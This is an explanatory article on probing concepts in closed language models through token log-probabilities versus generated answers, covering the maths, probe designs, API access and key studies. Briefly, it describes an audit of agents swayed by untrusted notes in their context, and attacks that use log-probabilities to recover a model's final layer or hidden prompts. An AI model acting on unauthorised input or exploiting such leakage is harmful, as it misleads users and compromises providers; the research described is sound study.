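# Token log-probabilities and generated answers as ways to probe concepts in closed language models

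## Token probabilities and concept probing

A large language model writes by repeatedly assigning probabilities to possible pieces of text, called tokens, and choosing among them. Many of the strongest models are *closed*, meaning that companies let people use them over the internet but keep their parameters and internal activations private. A researcher studying how a closed model organises a concept (whether it groups penguins with birds, or treats robins as better examples of birds) can use only the text it generates and, where the interface supplies it, the probability it gave to each token. Both come from the same computation, yet they can support different conclusions about the same concept. Some researchers trust the probabilities more, some trust the text more, and some trust neither without evidence from inside the model.

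### From text to probabilities

Models operate on *tokens*, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the example of "un", "der" and "stand", fragments that a model may store separately and combine into longer words. A model's vocabulary is a fixed list, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens (Hydari and Iqbal, *The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

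For each token in its context the model computes a vector of numbers, the *hidden state*. The hidden state at the last position, *h*, determines what may come next. Every token *i* in the vocabulary has its own learned vector *wᵢ* and offset *bᵢ*, and the model combines them with *h* into one raw score, the *logit*:

$$z_i = w_i^{\top} h + b_i$$

Logits can be negative and have no fixed sum. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities that add up to one. With *c* for the context and *T* for the *temperature*, a setting that the user can often choose, the formula is

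$$p_T(i \mid c) = \frac{\exp(z_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy customer-service model with four possible next tokens and logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Only the temperature changes from row to row:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
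| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

A low temperature piles probability onto the leading token and a high one spreads it out. The ranking stays the same throughout.

To write a reply, software called a decoder picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the context, and has the model compute a new distribution for the next position. *Greedy* decoding always picks the most probable token, so the model would look up the order at any of the three temperatures. *Sampling* picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so at temperature 2 the model would deny the request about once in thirteen tries. The number of possible replies grows very fast with length. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different twenty-token continuations, so any set of sampled replies is a tiny fraction of what the model could have written.

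### Log-probability, surprisal and log-odds

Interfaces usually report a token's probability as a *log-probability*, or logprob, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the token in its context. The logprob is 0 when the model is certain and falls further below 0 as the token becomes less likely (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). *Surprisal* is the logprob with its sign reversed, so a higher surprisal means a less expected token. The *log-odds* of two alternatives is the difference between their log-probabilities.

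Take an invented case. Given the words "A penguin is a", a model assigns probability 0.90 to "bird" and 0.02 to "fish", and spreads the remaining 0.08 over the rest of its vocabulary. Then:

- surprisal of "bird" = −ln 0.90 ≈ 0.11
- surprisal of "fish" = −ln 0.02 ≈ 3.91
- log-odds of "bird" over "fish" = ln(0.90 / 0.02) = ln 45 ≈ 3.81

The log-odds equals the difference between the two logits, divided by the temperature, because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels when one is divided by the other. At temperature 1, the log-odds is therefore the logit difference itself. At temperature 2, it would halve to 1.90, and odds of 45 to 1 would shrink to about 6.7 to 1. Comparing log-odds across experiments therefore requires knowing the temperature used in each.

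For a string of several tokens, the *chain rule* multiplies the probability of each token given all the tokens before it. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

$$\log p(x_1, \dots, x_L) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Suppose that, in the penguin example, "flightless" has probability 0.05, which is part of the leftover 0.08, and that "bird" follows "flightless" with probability 0.98. Then "flightless bird" has probability 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049 and log-probability −3.02. The same rule applies to a word that the vocabulary splits into pieces, and *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) adds the surprisals of the pieces to get the surprisal of the word. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) warns that how pieces are matched to words can change the estimates.

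Now suppose the researcher sees only text and samples ten replies at temperature 1. The most likely result is nine that begin with "bird" and one that begins with something else, and there is a 35 percent chance that all ten begin with "bird". Either way, the researcher learns correctly that the model's usual word for a penguin is "bird". The replies will also continue past the first word and may add that the bird cannot fly, which the two probabilities do not show. However, about 82 percent of such experiments will produce no "fish", and the ten replies then cannot distinguish a model that gives "fish" 0.02 from one that gives it 0.0002, although the log-odds would be 3.8 in the first model and 8.4 in the second. When "fish" appears once beside nine birds, the sample gives odds of 9 to 1, while the true odds are 45 to 1. More samples would narrow the gap, and the number needed depends on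 how rare the alternative is.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

The penguin prompt is an unfinished sentence, which suits some models better than others. A *base model* is trained only to predict text, so it continues whatever it receives. It may follow a quiz question with more quiz questions instead of an answer, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) illustrates with a question about the capital of Italy.

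An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model trained further on instructions paired with good responses, and often then on which of two responses people prefer. Most chat products use instruction-tuned models or *reasoning models*, which write intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before answering.

All of these can come from one base model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a direct-answering variant and a "thinking" variant of Mellum 2 from the same base model and the same mix of data. One variant can also be trained from another. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the instruction-tuned version of Olmo 3, an openly released model, started from an early stage of the reasoning version, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of adding reasoning.

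### What a concept probe tests

A *concept probe* is a set of test items built to show how a model sorts, relates or describes the things that fall under a concept. It uses several items because the result from a single sentence may reflect its particular wording. In *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) argue for testing concepts rather than single facts. They reason that someone who has the concept "left" can use it in an open-ended range of situations, so a test should vary the situations and keep the concept constant.

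The simplest probes test *category membership*, such as whether a penguin is a bird. Finer probes test *typicality*. English speakers rate robins as more typical birds than penguins, a finding that goes back to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, took Rosch's ratings of 565 items in ten categories and computed, for each item, the log-probability of the category word, such as "bird" after "A robin is a". They left the item's own name out of the score because one of their models split "ostrich" into "ostr" and "ich", and "ich" is almost certain after "ostr", which would have inflated the score of any sentence about ostriches. The log-probabilities correlated with the human ratings at between 0.24 and 0.41. These were small models of the GPT-2 generation, so the figures are no guide to current systems.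 A baseline program that only counted sequences of up to five words did nearly as well as some of the neural networks, so part of their apparent sense of typicality was plain word statistics.

*Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) notes that people seldom write that a sparrow is a bird. A model trained on what people write may therefore give "bird" a modest probability after "A sparrow is a", even if it does not treat sparrows as doubtful examples of birds.

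Other probes test properties. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, built 49,280 pairs of sentences such as "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly", and counted a model as correct when the property was more probable after the concept that has it. The models they tested did well when the two concepts were very different, such as a lion and tea for "is a mammal". Accuracy fell by as much as 25 points when the concepts were similar, so the difficulty of a property probe depends on which concepts it compares. To reduce the help from memorised phrases, they also introduced an invented animal ("A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly") and tested whether the models extended the robin's property to it.

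When a model accepts a new fact about one animal, similarity can also affect which other animals it extends the fact to. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, found that models extended new properties most readily when two categories were both taxonomically related and highly similar. A probe meant to measure one of these relations will tend to pick up the other unless its items separate the two.

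*Plausibility* probes test events as well as single nouns. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, used pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". Ivanova and colleagues used items in which the correct ending depends on the context. For example, if a piano is in front of Ali and he turns left, the piano is on his right, but if he turns right, it is on his left. Both endings appear with both contexts, so a model cannot succeed by favouring the ending that is more common in print.

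### Four ways to read the output

The *readout* is the quantity a researcher takes from the model's output as the measurement. One of the oldest readouts is the surprisal of *minimal pairs*, two strings that differ only in the feature under test. In this method, called *string scoring*, the researcher supplies both strings, the model generates nothing, and the researcher treats the string with the lower surprisal as the model's preference. Any other difference between the strings can also affect their probabilities. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-2 assigns the grammatical "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because writers mention one moon more often than several. Researchers commonly address this problem by keeping the scored words identical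 and changing only what precedes them. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) does this with modal verbs, comparing the surprisal of the same verb after contexts that call for different senses.

*Option probabilities* are the probabilities a model assigns to a fixed set of answers, such as Yes and No, often measured at the first token of the reply. In OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a model classifies a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, giving 97.23 percent to "Art" and 1.39 percent to "Sports". The generated text would show only "Art". Many option questions are *metalinguistic prompts*, which ask for a judgment about a piece of language instead of a continuation of it. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, contrast these prompts with direct measurement. For example,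 a researcher can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" directly after "The keys to the cabinet", or ask the model which word is most likely to come next. The literature often calls the second method "prompting" and contrasts it with probabilities, but Hu and Levy scored their prompts by the probability of the answer, and so did Kauf and colleagues for all but one of theirs. Their studies therefore mostly compare two kinds of probability measurement, and are less direct evidence about free text than the term "prompting" suggests.

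A *calibration curve* uses many option probabilities at once. The researcher groups answers by the probability the model gave them and plots the share of correct answers in each group. In a well-calibrated model, answers with probability 0.8 are right about eight times in ten. The curve requires an answer key, so it suits category membership better than typicality, where people themselves differ by degrees. It also guards against mistaking a high probability for knowledge. In another of OpenAI's examples, a model gave "True" a probability of 99.59 percent when asked whether an article had enough information to answer a question, although the article covered the question only in part.

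Researchers can also use the *generated answer*, the text that a model produces when a decoder picks its tokens one after another. They may ask for a label, a rating from 1 to 7 or a free description of penguins, and then count, code or compare the replies. This works with any interface that returns text. Researchers do not have to guess the possible answers in advance, so a reply can include a property that no option list contained. But each reply is one draw from the distribution (or its peak, under greedy decoding), and researchers have to decide which replies count as the same answer.

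### What the output leaves open

A log-probability can seem closer to the inside of a model than a sentence does, and Hu and Levy do treat a model's probabilities as its internal information. Kauf and colleagues, by contrast, class them as a direct measure of behaviour. The arithmetic favours caution. The log-odds of "bird" over "fish" at temperature 1 is

$$(w_{\text{bird}} - w_{\text{fish}})^{\top} h + (b_{\text{bird}} - b_{\text{fish}})$$

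which reduces the whole hidden state to a single number. Infinitely many different vectors *h* would give the same 3.81. The number constrains what the model may represent about penguins without identifying it, and the layers of computation that produced *h* remain out of sight. With an open model a researcher can take both measurements: *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* records the surprisal of each word and, separately, how far the hidden state moves from one word to the next.

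Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what anyone knows about how they do it. The gap matters for concept probes because a model's hidden states can encode a correct answer while the model generates a different one, according to work reviewed in *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026).

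Psychologists have long faced a similar problem, and they distinguish *competence*, an underlying capacity, from *performance*, its expression on a given occasion. A child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's beliefs because she misunderstood the question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to a base model that cannot reply in the format a test requires but may still show the capacity in the probabilities it gives to alternative endings. A pass also needs careful interpretation, because the five-word counter accounted for a good part of typicality using word statistics alone.

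## What closed interfaces return

Many closed models return no log-probabilities. Companies choose which probabilities to return, for which models and under which settings, and they have changed those choices several times since 2023. A probe that worked on one model may therefore be impossible to run on its successor.

### Supplied text and generated text

String scoring requires an interface that returns a log-probability for every token of a text the researcher supplies, even if the model would be very unlikely to write that text.

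Closed interfaces that still return log-probabilities generally do so only for tokens the model has generated. OpenAI's chat interface returns them for "each output token", according to its reference page, *Create chat completion*. It can also return the most probable alternatives at each position, but it does not return log-probabilities for the text in the prompt.

Researchers can recover part of string scoring from generated tokens. To compare "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", they can ask the model to continue the phrase, request one token, and look for both verbs among the alternatives returned. Dong repeats this process in an autocomplete tool for Google's Gemini models. The program sends longer and longer text, from "The" to "The best thing about living in Toronto is the", and reads the top candidates each time. For the last text, they include "diversity" and "food".

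Scoring a whole sentence this way takes one request per token. The method stops giving exact values as soon as the sentence contains a token outside the returned list, which is most likely in the implausible member of a pair, such as "A penguin can fly". Companies also train chat models to reply to a message rather than continue it, so the model divides probability between continuations such as "are" and all the ways of opening a reply.

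The usual substitute is a forced choice, which compares the probabilities of set answers, such as "Yes" and "No" after "Can a penguin fly?" Both answers are short and likely to appear in the list the interface returns. But this method gives the probability of an answer about a sentence instead of the probability of the sentence itself.

### OpenAI since 2023

OpenAI's early completions interface could return log-probabilities for text the user supplied. Hu and Levy report that the company removed this access in October 2023. In December 2023 OpenAI began to return log-probabilities for its chat models, but only for generated tokens, with a short list of alternatives at each position. From then on, researchers could ask an OpenAI chat model a forced-choice question but could not directly score the sentences in a minimal pair.

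Reasoning models restrict access further. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that no reasoning model had returned log-probabilities since o1-preview, released in September 2024. The developer who started the thread had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini and lost the log-probabilities their team used to judge how far to trust an answer.

OpenAI partly reversed this in November 2025 with GPT-5.1. That model and several later ones have a *reasoning effort* setting, and when it is set to "none", they answer without reasoning first. In another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4. All four returned the log-probability of the token they had generated. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternative tokens, but the other three produced a server error whenever the user asked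 for two or more. A later post in the thread reports that GPT-5.4 had begun to return 20 alternatives but that GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

These errors look more like faults than policy. When OpenAI means to refuse log-probabilities, its interface returns a specific message, such as "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", which these users did not receive. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to protect homework from AI cheating, obtained first-token probabilities from GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano. In the forum tests, a request that specified the number of alternatives but left out a second setting succeeded without returning log-probabilities, so a researcher could easily be misled into thinking that the model did not support them.

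For newer models the evidence is mostly indirect. OpenAI's *Model guidance* lists "none" among the effort settings of GPT-5.6 and does not mention log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from their requests whenever reasoning effort is anything other than "none". GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the series, do not accept "none", so neither can return log-probabilities. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept it, which implies that they return log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, although OpenAI does not state this outright and no published test confirms it.

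OpenAI has also announced that it will shut down the models with the best-established access to log-probabilities. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 are due to shut down on 14 January 2027, and GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. After those dates, nobody outside the company will be able to repeat a log-probability study of these models.

### Other providers

Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. Developers could request 1 to 20 alternatives per token, and Dong demonstrated the feature on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews also returned log-probabilities for a time. Users report in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that Vertex AI then began rejecting the same requests from one day to the next, with a message that the model did not support the feature.

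In 2026, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether the lack of log-probabilities in the newest Gemini models was a bug or a decision (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The reply was that the behaviour was "WAI" (working as intended) and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. It is less clear whether the older models still do. J_Kvt found that the feature still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in an earlier thread wrote that it had just stopped working on 2.5 as well.

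Anthropic's interface for its Claude models does not return log-probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed OpenRouter, a gateway that gives developers access to more than 500 models from more than 60 providers, and found that all the xAI models then available there returned eight log-probabilities per token. Later xAI models may differ.

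The broadest measure of access comes from the same survey, which sent the letter "x" to all 813 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider). Of the 710 that replied, 164, or 23 percent, returned log-probabilities on request. Fireworks and Microsoft's Azure returned five values per token, and most other providers returned 20. The 23 percent is a poor estimate for closed models, because many of the 164 endpoints served openly released models such as Qwen, Llama and Mistral, which researchers can download and use to score any string directly.

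| Models | Log-probabilities of generated tokens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 | Yes | Published studies |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | Yes, at reasoning effort "none"; alternatives sometimes fail | Users' tests; one published study for GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano |
| GPT-5.6 | Unclear | Accepts "none"; OpenAI's guidance does not mention log-probabilities |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Probably, at "none" | Implied by OpenAI's instructions |
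| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Follows from OpenAI's instructions |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, up to 20 alternatives | Google's 2025 launch; users' later reports conflict |
| Gemini 3.X | No | Reply on Google's forum, 2026 |
| xAI's models | Yes, eight values | Survey from 2025 |

This pattern of access pushes researchers towards older models. In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) compared ways of detecting false answers and read the 15 most probable tokens at each position from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both well behind the best current models. Chauhan used Claude Sonnet 4.6 only to judge other models' text. Providers return different amounts of detail, so to get comparable figures for Claude, Gemini and GPT models, Braun and colleagues asked each model every question 30 times and counted the written answers.

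A model can also change while its name stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and compared average log-probabilities of the first reply token, because individual values vary between calls. They flagged 37 suspected changes. None was among OpenAI's 19 endpoints, one was among xAI's 14, and 34 of the 37 affected openly released models. Nobody confirmed the changes, and two hosting companies replied that they could not share details. In controlled tests on small open models, however, the method could detect a single step of additional training. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, so a researcher whose probe runs over several weeks can afford to check whether the model has changed in that time.

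### When a token is missing from the list

Top-k truncation means that the interface returns only the *k* most probable tokens at each position. A token that is missing from the list still has a probability, and the list limits how large it can be. It cannot be more probable than the least probable token on the list. Nor can it exceed the *unlisted mass*, the probability that remains after adding up everything on the list. If *p₁* to *pₖ* are the listed probabilities in descending order, then

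$$p_{\text{missing}} \le \min\left(p_k,\; 1 - \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j\right)$$

The penguin example shows both limits. After "A penguin is a", the model gave "bird" 0.90, "flightless" 0.05 and "fish" 0.02. Suppose the next two most likely tokens are "small" at 0.015 and "black" at 0.010, and the researcher wants the probability of "mammal", which is not among these five.

| Values returned | Smallest listed | Unlisted mass | "mammal" is at most | Log-odds of "bird" over "mammal" are at least |
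|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 3.81 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 5.19 |

With three values, the smallest listed probability limits how probable an unlisted word can be, and with five, the total unlisted probability does. The one-value row describes an interface that returns the chosen token's probability and an empty list of alternatives, as some GPT-5 models did in the forum tests. In every row, the researcher learns only a minimum for the log-odds. A model that gives "mammal" a probability of 0.004 and one that gives it 0.000004 would produce the same five values, although their log-odds would differ by almost 7. When both words of a comparison are missing, the researcher can't tell from the list which is more probable.

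When a token is missing from the returned list of log-probabilities, researchers must either substitute a value or drop the item, and both choices can bias the result. Chauvin and colleagues substitute the smallest log-probability on the list. This works for detecting changes, which is their purpose, but in a concept probe it would overstate the missing word's probability and shrink the log-odds. Dropping the item is also risky. Items go missing when the model gives one answer a very low probability, so the remaining items understate how strongly the model favors one answer over the other.

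For the probability of an answer, Braun and colleagues count missing tokens as zero, which gives a lower bound. One answer can correspond to several tokens, since "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a leading space are usually separate entries in the vocabulary, and the researcher adds up the ones on the list. Take an invented list of five:

- "Yes" = 0.62
- "Yes" with a leading space = 0.11
- "No" = 0.20
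- "no" = 0.03
- "It" = 0.02

The listed forms of Yes add up to 0.73 and those of No to 0.23, with 0.02 unlisted. The true probability of a Yes answer is therefore at least 0.73, and at most 0.75 if all the unlisted probability belongs to other forms of Yes. The log-odds of Yes over No lie between ln(0.73 / 0.25) ≈ 1.07 and ln(0.75 / 0.23) ≈ 1.18. This range is narrow enough for most purposes, and stays narrow whenever the unlisted probability is much smaller than the probability of either answer.

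The lower bound fails if the interface *renormalises* the listed probabilities, rescaling them to add up to one. In this example, 0.73 would become 0.73 / 0.98 ≈ 0.745, which might be more than the true probability. A researcher can check for this by adding up the listed probabilities. In Dong's example of a restaurant review, the log-probabilities are −0.0214 for "Neutral", −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative", or probabilities of 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004. They add up to about 0.990, so these three have not been rescaled to add up to one. Rescaling would not affect the log-odds of two listed tokens, because it multiplies both probabilities by the same number.

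### A Yes/No substitute in practice

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) encountered the limits of closed interfaces in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*. They studied AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, to find out whether an agent's choices depend on information it has no authority to act on. In one example, a user asks an agent to send a contract to Alice. The prompt contains her address from a trusted directory, along with an outdated record and an untrusted note that name other recipients. The agent may choose the right address and still be influenced by the note.

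With open models, Liao and colleagues used string scoring. They fixed the correct action as a target string, summed the log-odds of its tokens for each of the 256 combinations of eight pieces of context, and calculated how much of the variation in the score involved unauthorised information. The interfaces for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not score target strings, so the researchers asked these models whether the context supported the proposed action and took the log-odds of "yes" over "no" at the first token. They asked once with the full context and once without the unauthorised pieces, and measured how much the log-odds changed. The other closed interfaces they tried either rejected the request or returned no usable log-probabilities.

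They applied this to 120 targets. In the open models, unauthorised information had strongly influenced half of these targets and weakly influenced the other half. On GPT-4o-mini, the log-odds moved by an average of 3.69 for the strong half and 2.98 for the weak half. On GPT-4o, the figures were 1.41 and 1.45, so the substitute did not separate the halves. These figures come from two wordings of the question. With a third wording, the researchers lost five GPT-4o-mini results because "yes" or "no" was missing from the list.

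The result for GPT-4o has at least two possible explanations. The Yes/No question may not be sensitive enough to detect the effect, or the items that influence GPT-4o may differ from those that influence the open models, which the researchers used to sort the targets. Only string scoring on GPT-4o itself could distinguish between these two explanations.

In a separate check on two open models, where both measurements were possible, Liao and colleagues repeated their full analysis on 60 targets with a Yes/No question in place of direct scoring. The two versions correlated at 0.73 for one model and 0.76 for the other. With a choice between options A and B, the correlations rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. A forced choice can therefore preserve much of the pattern that direct scoring finds, and the form of the question affects how much. The agreement could be lower for the simpler before-and-after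 comparison used on the GPT models, because the check covered only the full analysis over all combinations of context.

### What the numbers give away

Log-probabilities also carry information that companies may prefer to keep private. Two 2024 studies cited by Chauvin and colleagues, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* by Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, used log-probabilities to infer the number of entries in a model's hidden state and to recover its final layer, which turns the hidden state into logits. This is possible in principle because the model computes every logit from the same hidden state, so the logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can vary in only as many independent ways as the hidden state has entries. Other researchers have used log-probabilities to reconstruct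 a prompt they could not see. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) used small numerical differences between computing platforms to identify the hardware and software a model was running on.

The size of the hidden state doesn't show how a model sorts penguins and robins, because the architecture fixes that size regardless of what the model has learned about birds.

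The leaks give companies a motive to withhold log-probabilities, but OpenAI's error message and the reply on Google's forum give no reason for the restriction. Users have offered guesses. One contributor to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* believes that OpenAI was already calculating the returned values separately, to hide special tokens and very improbable ones, and then gave up the effort. If that were true, the returned values would not be the model's own probabilities, but the user offers no evidence. A user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* suggests that the reason was Google's move of its models from preview to full release.

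The timing suggests that leakage is not the full explanation. Google launched its feature more than a year after the 2024 studies, and OpenAI restored log-probabilities with GPT-5.1 later still. OpenAI also ties access to the reasoning setting, returning log-probabilities at "none" but not at "high". If a model uses the same parameters at every setting, as the design suggests, returning log-probabilities at "none" exposes the final layer just as much as returning them at "high" would. OpenAI's rule therefore probably has more to do with the reasoning itself, which the company hides from users and which affects the probabilities of the answer that follows. This explanation does not fit Google's refusal, which covers the whole 3.X series.

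## The case for reading probabilities

Researchers who prefer log-probabilities argue that comparing them directly tests whether a language model has learned a distinction, because the model computes next-token probabilities for any text it receives. If "are" is more probable than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", the model has learned something about English agreement. If a researcher instead asks which verb is correct, the model must also interpret the question, apply the distinction to the quoted phrase and reply in the requested format. A wrong answer could come from a failure at any of these steps.

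Hu and Levy made the best-known version of this argument. They treat metalinguistic judgment as a separate ability, which a model may lack even when it correctly assigns higher probabilities to grammatical sentences. Linguists had begun to ask models whether sentences were grammatical and to draw broad conclusions from the models' mistakes. Vittoria Dentella and colleagues, for example, concluded from GPT-3's judgments that it failed to understand even common words.

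This argument is testable. If a model could report its own predictions perfectly, its probabilities for "is" and "are" would be the same after the bare phrase as after a prompt that quotes the phrase and asks what comes next. Any gap means that the question also measures something besides the model's predictions.

### Four experiments on six models

Hu and Levy looked for that gap in four tasks.

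| Task | Items | Direct method | Metalinguistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 384 factual sentences and 222 news items | Probability of the true last word | Probability of the same word after a question about what comes next |
| Word comparison | 395 pairs | "arrow" against "interview" after "The archer released the" | The same two words after a question that offers both |
| Sentence judgment | 735 pairs testing syntax | Probability of each whole sentence | "Yes" against "No" when asked whether a sentence is good English |
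| Sentence comparison | The same 735 pairs | Probability of each whole sentence | "1" against "2" when shown both sentences |

The factual sentences had been public since 2018 and the models might have seen them, so the news items came from March 2023, after the models' training. The syntax pairs, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", came from two existing collections, SyntaxGym and BLiMP.

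Each task had three metalinguistic prompts. The simplest put a short question just before the sentence. Another told the model that it was a helpful writing assistant and gave it an instruction. The least direct quoted the sentence first and asked about it afterwards, which put more text between the sentence and the answer. Where a prompt listed two options, Hu and Levy ran it with the options in both orders and averaged the results.

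They tested three sizes of the open model Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models, one from the GPT-3 series and two from GPT-3.5. They left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface did not return token probabilities for chat models at the time.

The direct method scored best in nearly every comparison. Questions that showed both sentences of a pair worked better than questions about one sentence alone, at least for the models that scored above chance.

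Hu and Levy also checked whether the methods agreed item by item. For each pair, they calculated the difference in log-probability between the two alternatives under the direct method and under each prompt, then correlated the direct differences with each prompt's. For word prediction, they correlated the log-probabilities of the true word instead. The correlation was high for some prompts close to ordinary next-word prediction, and it generally fell as either the task or the wording moved further from it. These correlations are more informative than the accuracy scores because two methods can be equally accurate but succeed on different items.

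There were exceptions. The smallest Flan-T5 predicted last words best when it received an instruction, and the largest did relatively well with the most roundabout prompt. So did the GPT-3.5 models in the word comparison task. The clearest exception was a small follow-up in Mandarin Chinese, where the later GPT-3.5 model chose the right sentence in 60 percent of pairs by direct probability and in 80 percent with the prompts. Hu and Levy suggest that a model optimised for English scored bare Chinese sentences poorly and benefited from the extra Chinese text in the prompt. That is plausible, but it means that direct probability can also underestimate what a model knows.

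All six models are now far out of date. OpenAI has withdrawn string scoring, so nobody can repeat the whole experiment on its current models. The evidence about newer models comes from open ones.

### From grammar to concepts

Kauf and colleagues moved the comparison from grammar to knowledge of events. They reused the set of 395 pairs that includes the one about the archer and the arrow, and added a second set of 391 items in which swapping the two nouns makes the sentence implausible. Some swaps produce an impossible event ("The laptop bought the teacher") and others only an unlikely one ("The boy tutored the nanny"). They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, each with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the plausible sentence had the higher log-probability, with the base version first.

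| Pairs | Mistral | Falcon | MPT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award or battle | 91 / 93 | 92 / 91 | 93 / 93 | 99 |
| Impossible swaps | 95 / 93 | 97 / 94 | 93 / 93 | 100 |
| Unlikely swaps | 82 / 73 | 79 / 74 | 71 / 71 | 95 |

They then tried four prompts that asked about plausibility, and Falcon and MPT performed at chance on all four. On the same pairs, a model's probabilities separated the plausible from the implausible nine times in ten. This contrast is about the strongest evidence there is for reading probabilities.

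By contrast, when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral was given both sentences of an unlikely swap and asked which was more plausible, it was right 84 percent of the time, against 73 percent for its log-probabilities. But two other wordings scored 50 and 61 percent, and a fourth, for which guessing would have scored 25 percent, scored 46. A good prompt could therefore recover more than the log-probabilities did, but Kauf and colleagues could identify it only because they had the right answers, which a researcher exploring how a model organises an unfamiliar concept does not have.

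Instruction tuning also worsened the log-probability results on the hardest pairs. Mistral's score fell by nine points, and much of the loss across the three models came from sentences in the active voice. Most closed models are instruction-tuned, so results from base models may not carry over to them.

In a second experiment, with 100 items, Kauf and colleagues varied the context and kept the target sentence fixed. For example, "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" makes sense after a sentence about a canary costume but not after one about a cute child. The key word, "beak" in this example, was more probable after the context that made sense in 90 to 99 percent of items, depending on the model. The same was true of the whole target sentence in only 76 to 84 percent of items, because once the odd word had appeared, the models soon assigned higher probabilities to the words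 that followed. Researchers who read probabilities must therefore still decide which words to score.

Ivanova and colleagues built 4,374 world-knowledge items from 880 templates, using five sets of names and objects. The items, including the one about the piano beside Ali, cover 11 domains, from social relations to material properties. Each item has two contexts and an ending for each. A model earns one point if both endings are more probable after their own context than after the other, and half a point if only one is, so guessing scores 50 percent.

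Among 20 open models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, an instruction-tuned Falcon had the best log-probability score, at 80 percent, while people scored 95 percent. The models averaged 86 percent on social interactions and 62 percent on spatial relations, where people scored 96 percent. Changing only the names and objects moved some models' scores by up to 7 points.

Ivanova and colleagues also had the models write answers, either rating a scenario's plausibility from 1 to 5 or choosing which of two contexts fitted an ending. Their study therefore tests generated text more directly than Hu and Levy's. Log-probabilities did better in nearly all cases, even though each prompt included two worked examples. Many models wrote the same number for every item, but the scoring understated this problem by giving half credit for tied ratings. When ties counted as errors, accuracy on the rating task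 fell to 2 percent for the smaller MPT model and to 59 percent for the best performer, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters.

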